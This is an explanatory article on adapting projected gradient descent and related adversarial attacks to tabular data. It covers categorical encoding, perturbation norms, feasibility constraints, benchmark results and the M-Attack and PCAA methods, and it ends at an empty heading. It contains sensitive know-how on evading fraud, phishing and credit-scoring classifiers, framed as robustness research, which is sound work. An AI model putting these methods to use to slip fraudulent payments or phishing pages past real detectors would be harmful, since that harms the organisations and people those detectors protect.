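# Adapting projected gradient descent to tabular data: categorical features, mixed types and attacker effort

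## Gradient attacks and how a table row reaches a neural network

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm for finding inputs that a trained neural network misclassifies. It starts from an ordinary input, calculates how a slight change in each number would affect the network's error, and moves every number a small distance in the direction that increases the error. It then repeats these steps, while a fixed limit keeps the result close to the original. Researchers developed PGD for images, where every number is the brightness of a pixel and all pixels share one scale. A row in a bank's database may hold an age, a job category and an account balance, which have no common unit. Anyone applying PGD to such rows has to decide what a small step means for a job category, which altered rows are possible, and how to measure the attacker's effort.

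### Evasion attacks and the white-box setting

PGD is an evasion attack, which means it changes an input at prediction time so that a trained model misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The attacker does not alter the model or its training data.

Adversarial attacks are a concern for tabular data because models that score it are often used to decide who gets money or to catch wrongdoing. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 53 studies, gives the example of a fraud detector that lets a fraudulent payment through once the amount changes from 100 to 101 euros. In credit scoring, the attacker wants the model to put a borrower in the wrong risk class. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fake Google page that a phishing detector flags correctly, and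 looks for small changes to the page's address and HTML that would get it past the detector. Engineers run the same attacks on their own models to find out how easily the models fail.

Most of these tests are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model and can compute its gradients. Few real fraudsters are in that position. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs, are more common in practice. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) justifies the white-box choice on the grounds that it assumes the worst case and that most published methods are already white-box, which makes results easier to compare. The worst-case argument seems stronger, but it holds only for the best possible white-box attack. Any particular algorithm may miss adversarial examples that exist, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness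 than a successful one is of vulnerability.

Some evidence also suggests that an attacker's ignorance of the model gives only limited protection. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. An attacker who had only 100 sample files and the detector's labels for them could train a copy, attack the copy, and fool the original detectors almost as often as an attacker with full knowledge of them.

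Ben-Tov and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a search for a change δ to a row x with true label y. The model must misclassify x + δ, the new row must satisfy a set of constraints, and the effort needed to make the change must stay within a limit. Plain PGD handles misclassification and one kind of effort limit, but it does not enforce the constraints.

### PGD step by step

Suppose the model outputs a probability for each class. The loss L(x, y) turns these into a single number that grows as the model does worse on the true class y. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of y. A model that assigns 0.9 to the true class has a loss of 0.11. With two classes, the prediction changes to the wrong class once the loss passes 0.69. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, while the attacker keeps them fixed and raises it by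 adjusting x.

The gradient ∇ₓL, or g, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each coordinate of the input rises. For a small change δ, the loss goes up by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, with one term per coordinate. If no coordinate may move by more than α, this sum is largest when every coordinate moves by exactly α, upward where its gradient is positive and downward where it is negative. The step is therefore α · sign(g), where α is the step size. A coordinate that barely affects the prediction moves just as far as one that dominates it. This is acceptable on an image, but on a table it means that unmodified PGD changes nearly every column.

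The approximation holds only near the current point, so PGD takes many short steps and computes a new gradient each time. Unchecked, these would carry the input further and further away. After each step PGD therefore projects, which means replacing the current point with the nearest point in the allowed set. If the budget ε limits the largest single change, projection is just clipping: coordinate i goes back into the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, where xᵢ is its original value. Written out, with Π for the projection, the update is

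xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses this standard form, in which the projection applies to the whole updated input. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead print xₜ + Π(α · sign(…)), where Π applies only to the step. Taken literally, this would limit each step but not the total change. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, no step would trigger the projection, and a hundred steps could move a coordinate 10 units from its starting value. Their description of Π and the pseudocode for their own algorithm both clip the sample, so this looks like a notation error with no effect on their experiments.

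The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε. PGD takes several steps and usually begins from a random point inside the allowed set, so repeated runs explore different regions. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which is largely why PGD became the default test. But their experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs, where every point in the allowed set is a valid image. With tabular data, a point in the allowed set may not be a valid row, so the conjecture doesn't automatically apply.

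Gradient steps followed by projection had already worked on data close to a table. The PDF detectors of Biggio and colleagues took as input a count for each of about 100 keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to break the file, so the attack could only increase counts, and the budget was the number of keywords added. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Neural networks were much harder to evade, but apparently only because their output was nearly flat far from the boundary between the classes, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. When the attack also favoured rows that resembled legitimate files, the search no longer stalled and the networks failed too.

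### Four ways to measure a change

Biggio and colleagues hold that the distance in an attack should reflect the attacker's effort, and that the right choice of distance depends on the application. Most attacks use one of four norms to measure it. For example, these norms can measure the size of a change to four numerical features, δ = (3, 0, −4, 0).

- ℓ0 counts the changed features: 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
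- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 4.

A budget in one norm can be very loose in another. An ℓ∞ budget of 4 allows the change (4, 4, 4, 4), which alters four features and has an ℓ1 norm of 16. This hardly matters for an image, because a faint change to every pixel is still faint. It matters more for a table, where altering three columns might require an attacker to forge a payslip, move house and open a new account. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measure effort by both how far each feature moves and how many features move.

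### From a row to a vector

A neural network accepts only numbers, so someone has to convert the row first. The Adult data, a standard test set drawn from census records, serves well as an example. The task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. Consider a person aged 39 who works 40 hours a week in the private sector, and suppose for brevity that the work-class column has only three values: private, self-employed and government. (The real column has more.)

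Ages and hours are scaled. Min–max scaling subtracts the column's minimum and divides by its range. Ages in the Adult data run from 17 to 90 and weekly hours from 1 to 99, so an age of 39 becomes 22/73 = 0.301 and 40 hours becomes 39/98 = 0.398. The common alternative, standardisation, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. An attack budget of ε = 0.3 lets an age move by about 22 years under min–max scaling and by about 4 years under standardisation, because the standard deviation of age in the Adult data is roughly 13.6 years. Two papers that both report ε = 0.3 may therefore be describing quite different attackers.

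The work class needs different treatment, because numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 would impose a meaningless order. One-hot encoding gives each category its own coordinate, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise, so private becomes (1, 0, 0). The row's three features now take up five coordinates, (0.301, 0.398, 1, 0, 0).

Moving this person to self-employment changes the last three coordinates by (−1, +1, 0). Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, record this as a distance of 2 because two coordinates have changed, but the attacker has changed only one feature, so ℓ0 should count it as one. The ℓ2 length is √2, or about 1.41, whichever two categories are involved. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, object to this fixed length. Changes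 to numerical features can often mislead the model at far smaller ℓ2 distances, so a tight budget nearly rules out category changes, while a budget loose enough to permit them also allows excessive changes to the numerical columns.

Some networks, such as TabNet, which was designed for tables, use learned embeddings instead. An embedding represents each category as a short list of numbers, say (0.2, −1.1) for private, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network. The gradient then applies to the embedding, but the same difficulty remains, because a step from (0.2, −1.1) to (0.3, −1.0) almost certainly lands on a point that belongs to no category.

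### One plain step on the Adult row

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for PGD on tables. The example here uses that budget, a step size of 0.1, and a made-up gradient that is positive for age, hours and self-employed and negative for private and government. The table shows the results of taking one step on the raw columns and, separately, one on min–max scaled columns, with the scaled result converted back into years and hours.

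| Coordinate | Original | Step on raw columns | Step on scaled columns, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 39 | 39.1 | 46.3 |
| Hours per week | 40 | 40.1 | 49.8 |
| Private | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Self-employed | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Government | 0 | 0 (clipped from −0.1) | 0 (clipped from −0.1) |

The work class is now 0.9 private and 0.1 self-employed, which isn't a valid category. Silva and colleagues list the ways a one-hot block can be invalid: it can contain a value other than 0 or 1, have several active categories, or have none. More steps don't help, because changing the category requires moving two coordinates by 1 each, and the budget limits each coordinate's total change to 0.3. PGD can therefore get no further than 0.7 private and 0.3 self-employed.

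Age and hours have also stopped being whole numbers, although the Adult data records both as integers. In the constrained versions of their attacks, Silva and colleagues round numbers to integers and keep only the largest coordinate in each one-hot block. Here, on the raw columns, the furthest PGD can get is 39.3 years, 40.3 hours and 0.7 private. The same corrections turn that back into 39, 40 and private, which is the original row. If the model had misclassified the uncorrected version, the attack would have succeeded only because of values that no census form could contain.

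The same step size produces very different changes in different columns. On the raw columns, a step of 0.1 is about five weeks of age, six minutes of work or a tenth of a change of job sector. In the Adult data's capital-gains column, which runs to 99,999 dollars, it is ten cents. Ben-Tov and colleagues criticise plain PGD for using a single fixed step. They ran it as a baseline with a step of 1 and a budget of 100, settings that presumably suit columns in their natural units. A step of 1 adds a year to the person's age but can switch a one-hot coordinate on or off. After scaling, a step of 0.1 moves age and hours each by a tenth of their range, but for age that is more than seven years. Scaling doesn't help with job sector, because a fraction of a category doesn't correspond to a fraction of a range.

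The Adult data is an especially bad case because, in the version Ben-Tov and colleagues used, no column can legally hold a fraction. Seven of the thirteen features are categorical and six are whole numbers. Their bank-marketing data has two continuous features out of eleven, and their phishing data has two out of ten. Biggio and colleagues had already noted that gradient methods in discrete spaces pass through infeasible points, and suggested moving to the feasible neighbour best aligned with the gradient. Later adaptations such as TabPGD make the discrete choice inside the attack loop.

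All the failures so far break structure constraints, which are rules about a single feature's type, permitted values and encoding. A relation constraint links several features, and a row can break one while satisfying every structure constraint. For example, an Adult row that describes a never-married husband contains two values that are each permitted and validly encoded but contradict each other. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% point to other sites. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that some features, such as date of birth, should not change at all. By that standard, an attacker should not change the age in the earlier example.

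Even a feasible row may not be a fair test, because the change may also alter the correct answer. Changing an applicant's status from employed to unemployed gives an ℓ0 distance of 1 and may satisfy every constraint, but a lender who then refuses the loan has arguably made no mistake. A small norm more or less guarantees that the correct answer stays the same for an image, but for a table row this needs a separate argument.

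### Counting successes

The success rate is the share of attacked rows that the model misclassifies. The feasible success rate is the share that are misclassified and also feasible, meaning they satisfy the study's constraints. For the same altered rows, a study that checks only types and ranges will report a higher feasible success rate than one that also checks relations. Robust accuracy is the model's accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

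The choice of rows to divide by can change these numbers considerably. Suppose a model classifies 860 of 1,000 rows correctly, close to the 86.1% that Ben-Tov and colleagues report for a simple network on the Adult data. An attack on those 860 rows flips 600, of which 150 are feasible. The success rate is 600/860, or 69.8%, and the feasible success rate is 150/860, or 17.4%. Robust accuracy over all 1,000 rows is 26.0%. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that success rate and robust accuracy add up to 1 when the attack uses only rows that the model first classified correctly. They don't add up to 1 here because robust accuracy also covers the 140 rows that the model misclassified before the attack. The definition in *CaFA* counts every misclassified test row and divides by all test rows, which would give 74.0% if those 140 rows stayed misclassified.

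### Models without a gradient

PGD needs a model that is differentiable, or at least has a useful slope almost everywhere. A decision tree has no useful slope because it sorts rows by thresholds, such as whether weekly hours exceed 42, and its output is the same for 39, 40 and 41 hours. The gradient is zero between thresholds and undefined at them, so PGD has no direction to follow. Random forests and boosted trees such as XGBoost combine many trees, and their output is also flat between thresholds. This limits what PGD can test, since tree ensembles are widely used in industry.

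Attackers can work around the lack of a usable gradient in tree ensembles. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, search over combinations of leaves, the end points of the trees, changing one leaf at a time. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replace each hard split with a smooth S-shaped curve so that gradient attacks can run on the ensemble. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) uses a random search guided by the model's output scores and applies it to phishing data, among other datasets.

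A fourth route is to attack a stand-in for the target model. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to imitate XGBoost's output probabilities, ran a PGD variant on the imitation, and fed the altered rows to the real model. On traffic data from household devices, with an ε of 0.5 in standardised units, this changed 64.7% of the predictions that XGBoost had got right. Random noise of the same maximum size changed 26.1%, so the whole 64.7% should not be credited to the attack. On a different set of network data, at the same budget, the attack beat noise by less than one percentage point against TabICL, a pretrained model for tables. Nassiri and colleagues let every feature change and did not enforce feature types or relations between features, so these success rates do not account for feasibility, and the feasible success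 rates could be much lower.

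## Image attacks run on tables without modification

The Adult example suggests that an image attack run on a table will turn a job category into a set of fractions. TabAttackBench, a benchmark that He and colleagues published in 2025, tested five unmodified image attacks on eleven datasets. The targets were logistic regression (a linear model), a multilayer perceptron (MLP, the plainest kind of neural network), and two networks designed for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. Three datasets mix numbers and categories: Adult, Electricity, and COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting reoffending. The other eight hold only numbers. The benchmark uses min–max scaling to put all numerical columns on a range from 0 to 1, and it one-hot encodes all categories.

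### The five attacks

FGSM, BIM and PGD limit the largest change to any one coordinate, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the change with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

- **FGSM** takes a single step of size ε.
- **BIM**, the basic iterative method, starts at the original row and takes several smaller steps of the same kind. After each step it clips the row back into the budget.
- **PGD** differs from BIM only in its random starting point.
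- **DeepFool** treats the model as linear near the current row and moves straight towards the closest point where the predicted class would change. It repeats this until the class does change, with a small overshoot to make sure of crossing the boundary.
- **Carlini–Wagner (C&W)** minimises the length of the change plus a constant c times a penalty for leaving the prediction correct. It tries several values of c to find a short change that still fools the model.

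He and colleagues tried budgets from 0.01 to 1 and added random Gaussian noise as a baseline.

### Four measures of visibility

The benchmark scores each attack on its success rate and on four measures of how noticeable the changes would be to someone checking the data, and lower is better on all four.

- **Proximity** is the ℓ2 distance between the original row and the altered one.
- **Sparsity** is the share of coordinates that changed. Despite the name, a high value means that the attack changed many of them.
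- **Deviation** is the share of altered rows that count as outliers.
- **Sensitivity** divides the change in each numerical column by that column's standard deviation and adds up the results. A shift of 0.1 counts for more in a column whose values lie close together.

Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, √(δV⁻¹δᵀ), where δ is the change and V is the covariance matrix of the data. This distance is larger for changes that go against the usual relationship between columns. In a table of heights and weights, adding 10 cm and 10 kg gives a smaller distance than adding 10 cm and removing 10 kg. A row counts as an outlier when the distance passes a threshold from the chi-squared distribution. That threshold suits distances from the centre of the data, but the printed formula measures distance from the original row. Taken literally, the formula would flag a row that moved a long way, even from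 an unusual position to a typical one.

### How often the attacks succeed

On Adult and COMPAS, FGSM, BIM and PGD fooled the models more often than DeepFool and C&W did. The attacks needed larger budgets to fool the two transformers as often as the other models. On Electricity, nearly every attack worked, and even C&W had a success rate close to 100% on three of the four models.

The benchmark presents success rates as curves, but an earlier paper by the same group, *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024), gives exact figures. They ran four of the same attacks on logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier and an MLP, with ε = 0.3 for FGSM and PGD. The table gives their MLP results on Adult, which had 12 features in their version, and on a breast cancer dataset with 30 numerical features.

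| Attack | Adult: success rate | Adult: features changed | Breast cancer: success rate | Breast cancer: features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.65% | 3.69 of 12 | 96.88% | 29.84 of 30 |
| PGD | 85.15% | 3.69 of 12 | 96.88% | 29.86 of 30 |
| DeepFool | 84.51% | 4.74 of 12 | 96.88% | 29.84 of 30 |
| C&W | 45.19% | 3.09 of 12 | 82.81% | 29.81 of 30 |

A success rate of 85% on Adult probably means that almost no rows withstood the attack. The MLP's ordinary accuracy on Adult was 85.23%, and across all five datasets and three models, the success rates of FGSM and PGD lie within three percentage points of the model's accuracy. An attack that reverses every prediction in a two-class task would produce this pattern, because the rows the model had right become wrong and the rows it had wrong become right. C&W had a success rate of 14.76% against the linear support vector classifier on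 Adult, but that model's error rate without any attack was 14.65%, so C&W achieved practically nothing.

The breast cancer figures also need some care because each corresponds to a whole number of rows out of 64 (96.88% is 62 of 64), so one row changes a figure by about 1.6 percentage points.

FGSM does almost as well as PGD in both studies, which would be surprising on images. On a linear model the gradient points the same way everywhere, so many small steps end up where one large step does. In the 2024 study, FGSM and PGD have identical success rates on both linear models. The MLP results are close enough to suggest that the small networks used on these tables are nearly linear within the budget.

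An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. In the benchmark, BIM's success rate against FT-Transformer on MiniBooNE, a dataset with 50 numerical columns, fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget grew. A larger budget allows every altered row that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot get worse. When He et al. cut the step-size setting from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, the drop disappeared. Anyone who had run only the default settings might have concluded that FT-Transformer resists large changes.

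### Numbers change and categories stay

The benchmark's central finding is that every attack except PGD changes mostly numerical features. When FGSM, BIM and DeepFool attacked the neural networks on Adult and COMPAS, they changed most numerical columns but at most about 1% of the coordinates that encode categories. On Electricity, which has seven coordinates of each kind, FGSM and BIM changed 99% of the numerical ones and none of the categorical ones.

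On the all-numerical datasets, FGSM, BIM and PGD generally changed 80–100% of the columns. DeepFool and C&W sometimes changed fewer. DeepFool changed 17–24% of the 28 columns in Higgs, and C&W changed 5–28% of those in MiniBooNE. On the breast cancer dataset, though, every attack changed more than 80% of the columns, consistent with the 2024 figures.

The attacks neglect categories largely because switching a one-hot category changes two coordinates, which alone gives an ℓ2 distance of √2, or 1.41. On Adult, DeepFool's average distance was between 0.30 and 0.41 depending on the model, and C&W's was at most 0.13. An attack that minimises ℓ2 distance can usually cross the boundary by adjusting numerical features, moving less than a third as far as it would by switching one category.

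Rounding each one-hot block to its largest coordinate reduces the perturbation needed to switch categories. The coordinates for the old and new categories each have to move by only slightly more than 0.5, a Euclidean distance of √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. That is still well above the average distances.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attack can lower the active coordinate to no less than 1 − ε and raise any other coordinate in the block to no more than ε. Another coordinate can become the largest only if ε > 1 − ε, or ε > 0.5. With ε = 0.3, as in the earlier example, rounding always restores the original category.

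The same budget of 0.3 lets the capital-gains column in the Adult data move by about 30,000 dollars. A valid category switch without rounding needs ε = 1, which lets every numerical column take any value in its range. A single ℓ∞ budget therefore cannot allow categories to change while keeping the numbers close to their original values. This problem seems to me more basic than how well any of the five attacks performs, because a better search would face the same limits.

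### What PGD did to the categories

PGD seemed to be the exception because it changed about 50% of the category coordinates on every model and every mixed dataset. That figure is possible only if the altered rows contain fractional categories. A valid switch changes exactly two coordinates. Adult encodes eight categorical columns in 99 coordinates, so even a row with a new category in all eight columns would differ from the original in only 16 of them, or 16%. The equivalent maximums are 32% for COMPAS and 29% for Electricity. These limits count against He and colleagues' suggestion that PGD's projection step lets it navigate the discrete space of one-hot categories.

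The fractions probably come from PGD's random start, which adds a random offset between −ε and ε to each coordinate before PGD computes any gradient. Most category coordinates are 0. If values must stay between 0 and 1, PGD clips any negative result back to 0, so only the positive offsets remain and about half of these coordinates change by chance.

The measured distances support this reading. PGD's average ℓ2 distance for the MLP on Adult was 4.42. He and colleagues give 0.3 as the standard budget for these comparisons, but moving all 105 coordinates by 0.3 produces a distance of only 0.3 × √105, or 3.07. Their appendix lists a budget of 1 for this model and dataset, which fits better. A clipped random offset has an average squared size of ε²/6, so with ε = 1 the 99 category coordinates contribute 16.5 to the squared distance. They alone give a distance of 4.06, and changes to the six numerical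 columns can easily account for the rest. If the gradient had also driven the category coordinates to their limits, the distance would have been around 7. For FT-Transformer, the appendix lists a budget of 0.5. The same calculation then gives 2.03 for the category coordinates, close to the measured total of 2.25.

FGSM and BIM left the same coordinates untouched, probably because the gradient there was zero. FGSM moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, so a change rate near zero suggests a zero gradient. This happens when a network uses the one-hot block only to look up an embedding, because no gradient passes through the look-up. Rounding is a less plausible cause, because it would also have erased PGD's fractional changes wherever the budget was below 0.5.

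Logistic regression multiplies every coordinate by a weight, so it has a gradient for each one. On this model, FGSM and BIM changed roughly 40–52% of the category coordinates, much as PGD did. The claim that only PGD changes categories therefore holds for the neural networks but not for logistic regression. The attacks did not reliably produce valid new categories on either type of model.

### Why the 2024 study found something else

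In the 2024 study, PGD almost never changed categorical features. On the Adult dataset, where four of the twelve features are numerical, it changed an average of 3.7 features per row. In the 6,513 rows it altered for each model, it never changed race, sex or marital status.

Rounding probably explains the difference, since both studies used one-hot encoding. In the 2024 results, PGD's average ℓ2 distance for the MLP on Adult was 0.566. Moving four numerical columns by 0.3 each gives 0.6 even without fractional changes to the categories, which suggests that He and colleagues converted the rows back to valid categories before measuring them. With a budget of 0.3, this conversion always restores the original category. The 2024 settings also list no random start for PGD. In the benchmark, however, the random fractions apparently stayed in the rows, and some budgets were well above 0.5.

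DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, and the 2024 settings made it overshoot by only one part in a million. On a linear model, every coordinate that DeepFool moves helps carry the row across the boundary, so restoring the categories would move it back across. Yet DeepFool still had a success rate of 85.32% against the linear support vector classifier on Adult. The success rates therefore probably describe rows with fractional categories, while the feature counts describe the same rows after conversion. If so, the success rates for feasible rows could be considerably lower.

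DeepFool has no fixed cap on the size of its changes, so it sometimes switched categories. Against the MLP on Adult, it changed marital status in 1,096 of the 6,513 rows, race in 648 and sex in 345. In one COMPAS row, it lowered a man's age from 80 to 18, raised his prior offences from 0 to 38 and changed his race, but left his age category at "Greater than 45". Each value is permitted on its own, but the age and age category together break a relation constraint, and the row now describes a different person.

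### Coordinates and columns

The two studies also count changes in different units. The benchmark's version of Adult has 14 columns, which become 105 coordinates after encoding, and the benchmark reports sparsity as a share of those coordinates. The feature counts in the 2024 study are consistent with counting the original columns. The table compares the two units for the same changes to an Adult row in the benchmark.

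| Change to the row | Share of 14 columns | Share of 105 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| One category switched | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| All six numerical columns changed | 42.9% | 5.7% |
| All eight categories switched | 57.1% | 15.2% |

An attack that changes every number in the row gets a better sparsity score than one that switches four categories, even though it changes more columns. The benchmark's sparsity figures for mixed data therefore cannot be compared with counts of original columns. For the all-numerical datasets, the two counts are the same.

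### Combining the measures

He and colleagues also rescale the four measures, combine them into one imperceptibility score with a harmonic mean, and plot that score against the success rate. They find that DeepFool offers the best compromise between the two. FGSM, BIM and PGD are effective but noticeable, and C&W is hard to notice but often fails.

They chose the harmonic mean so that a weakness on any one measure would show clearly in the total. But a harmonic mean is most sensitive to low values, and on this scale low values are good. An attack that scores 0.9 on three measures and 0.01 on the fourth has a harmonic mean of about 0.04, which looks excellent even though the attack did badly on three of the four. The separate measures also support the ranking of the attacks, so it doesn't depend entirely on this score. On Adult, nearly all rows altered by FGSM, BIM and PGD counted as outliers,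 compared with 20–46% for DeepFool and 14–34% for C&W.

None of the four measures accounts for whether a row is valid, so a row that lists a person's employment as 0.7 private and 0.3 self-employed can score well on all of them. By contrast, *TabularBench*, a benchmark from 2024, tests over 200 models with CAA, an attack developed for tables. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that it discards altered rows that violate the constraints.

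Dyrmishi and colleagues found 61 attacks on tabular data in the literature. Of the 19 that were gradient-based, they classed 13 as adaptations of image attacks. These adaptations usually add a projection onto valid rows or a penalty in the loss for breaking constraints. Among the more extensive adaptations, LowProFool weights changes by feature importance, and a few attacks search a continuous latent space and convert the result back into a row. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that small changes to existing attacks may be enough in many situations, but that categorical features and complex relations between columns often need specialised methods.

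## Choosing categories through probabilities: M-Attack and PCAA

An attacker can treat 0.7 private and 0.3 self-employed as the probabilities of drawing each work class at random, rather than as a single work class, which would be invalid. Every row drawn then has one valid work class, and the attacker can still adjust the probabilities in small steps. Two attacks from 2022 use this idea, and Han Xu is the first author of both. *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-Attack, which handles tables of numbers and categories. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) introduces PCAA, which handles categories only.

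### From categories to probabilities

Both attacks give each categorical feature i a list of probabilities πᵢ, one for each category. They then search for the probabilities that maximize the expected loss, which is the average loss over rows sampled using those probabilities. Suppose an Adult row has a loss of 0.2 if the work class is private, 1.1 if it is self-employed and 0.4 if it is government. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.47. Moving 0.1 of probability from private to self-employed raises it to 0.56. Because the expected loss changes gradually with the probabilities, the attack can use gradients to adjust them.

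Searching over probabilities instead of categories does not change the best achievable result. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so no set of probabilities does better than the best single row, and putting all the probability on that row does equally well. In practice, the search can still get stuck before reaching that row.

With one feature, the attacker could calculate the expected loss exactly. But eight features with twelve categories each have about 430 million combinations, so the attack has to estimate the expected loss from random draws. An ordinary draw has no useful gradient, because a slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn category unchanged and occasionally switches it to another.

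Both attacks solve this with a method from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. For each category j, draw a random number gⱼ = −ln(−ln uⱼ), where uⱼ is uniform between 0 and 1, and add it to ln πⱼ. The category with the largest total then follows the probabilities π exactly. All the randomness is now in g, but picking the largest total still involves a jump. Jang and colleagues replace that last step with a softmax, which gives every category a share:

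yⱼ = exp((ln πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((ln πₖ + gₖ)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how close the shares come to a definite choice. Take π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for private, self-employed and government, and suppose the random numbers are (0.1, 1.5, −0.3). The totals are −0.26, −0.11 and −2.60, so the draw is self-employed. At τ = 1 the softmax gives (0.444, 0.514, 0.042), and at τ = 0.1 it gives (0.19, 0.81, 0.00). Low temperatures produce nearly valid rows, but the gradient varies much more from draw to draw than at high temperatures. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and gradually lower it.

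This means the network still receives fractional categories while the attack computes its gradients. Jang and colleagues also describe a "straight-through" variant that gives the network the definite category and uses the softened one only for the gradient. With either variant, the attacker makes an ordinary draw at the end, so fractional categories may misdirect the search but cannot appear in the final row. TabPGD instead commits to a definite category at every step.

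The softened draw also lets gradients pass through an embedding look-up, the step that probably blocked FGSM and BIM in the benchmark. The attack can feed the network an average of the category embeddings, weighted by the shares y. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had already done this against text classifiers. Its Gumbel Attack trains a separate network to propose changes for any input, whereas M-Attack and PCAA optimise new probabilities for each row.

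### M-Attack's numerical step

M-Attack avoids the conflict within a single ℓ∞ budget by setting separate budgets for numerical and categorical features. The absolute changes to the numerical features may add up to at most ε₁, and at most ε₂ categorical features may change. M-Attack also uses a penalty to limit how unusual the new row looks.

The attack starts from the original row. On each pass, it updates the numerical features and the probabilities using the same objective, then projects both back into their allowed sets.

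The numerical update comes from an existing version of PGD for ℓ1 budgets. Each step raises the objective as much as possible while keeping the sum of absolute changes to at most α, which means putting all of α on the coordinate with the largest absolute gradient. With a gradient of (0.5, −2, 1) and α = 0.1, the step is (0, −0.1, 0), which raises the objective by about 0.2. Spreading the 0.1 evenly over the three coordinates would raise it by about 0.12. Plain PGD changes nearly every column on every pass, while ten of these steps change at most ten columns, and fewer if the same column has the largest absolute gradient more than once.

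If the total change exceeds ε₁, the projection shrinks every change by the same amount, stopping at zero. Suppose the changes are (0.5, −0.3, 0.05) and ε₁ is 0.6. Shrinking by 0.1 gives (0.4, −0.2, 0), which returns the third column to its original value. Clipping to an ℓ∞ budget never restores a column this way.

An ℓ1 budget encourages few changes but doesn't guarantee them. A budget of 0.6 allows a single change of 0.6 in one column, but it also allows twelve changes of 0.05.

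### The penalty for changing categories

The attack updates the probabilities along their own gradient, which it obtains through Gumbel-softmax. M-Attack's pseudocode starts them at exactly 1 for the original category and 0 for the rest. Implemented literally, this could keep the attack from starting, because a category at exactly 0 has no gradient when τ is below 1. The search space excludes 0 and 1, so the code presumably starts the probabilities slightly inside those limits.

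Without a limit, the attack would change a category whenever doing so raised the loss. The number of changed categories jumps from one whole number to the next, so M-Attack and PCAA both replace it with a cross-entropy penalty. If feature i keeps its original category with probability pᵢ, it adds −ln pᵢ to the total cross-entropy. The penalty applies only to the part of this total above a threshold ζ.

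| Probability of keeping the category | Expected changes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 |

The substitute closely matches the expected number of changes while the probabilities stay close to the original row. Three features that each keep their category with probability 0.9 have 0.3 expected changes and a penalty of about 0.32. A feature that keeps its category with probability 0.1, however, adds 0.9 expected changes but a penalty of 2.3. As a change of category becomes certain, the penalty grows without limit, although one feature can count as at most one change.

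This distorts the search. ζ must be at least 2.3 to let one feature's probability of keeping its original category fall to 0.1 without a penalty. The same threshold would let 21 features each fall to 0.9, which amounts to 2.1 expected changes. The penalty therefore favours small probabilities of change in many features over a large probability in one, although the limit is meant to keep the number of changed features low.

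Xu and his co-authors chose cross-entropy because it is differentiable, but the expected number of changes is differentiable too. It is the sum of 1 − pᵢ over the features, so an attack could penalise it directly. Cross-entropy never underestimates this number, since −ln p is never smaller than 1 − p. If the penalty total is below ζ, so is the expected number of changes.

That guarantee holds only if the probabilities for each feature add up to 1, and neither attack's projection, as printed, enforces this. M-Attack keeps each entry between 0 and 1, and PCAA between 0 and a large constant. If private and self-employed both had entries near 1, Gumbel-softmax would pick each about half the time, yet the penalty for leaving private would be close to zero. The code presumably rescales the entries before computing the penalty.

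After the last pass, M-Attack draws several rows from the final probabilities and keeps the one with the highest objective value. A drawn row can change more categories than ε₂ allows, so the attacker still has to count the changes in the chosen row.

### Keeping the row plausible

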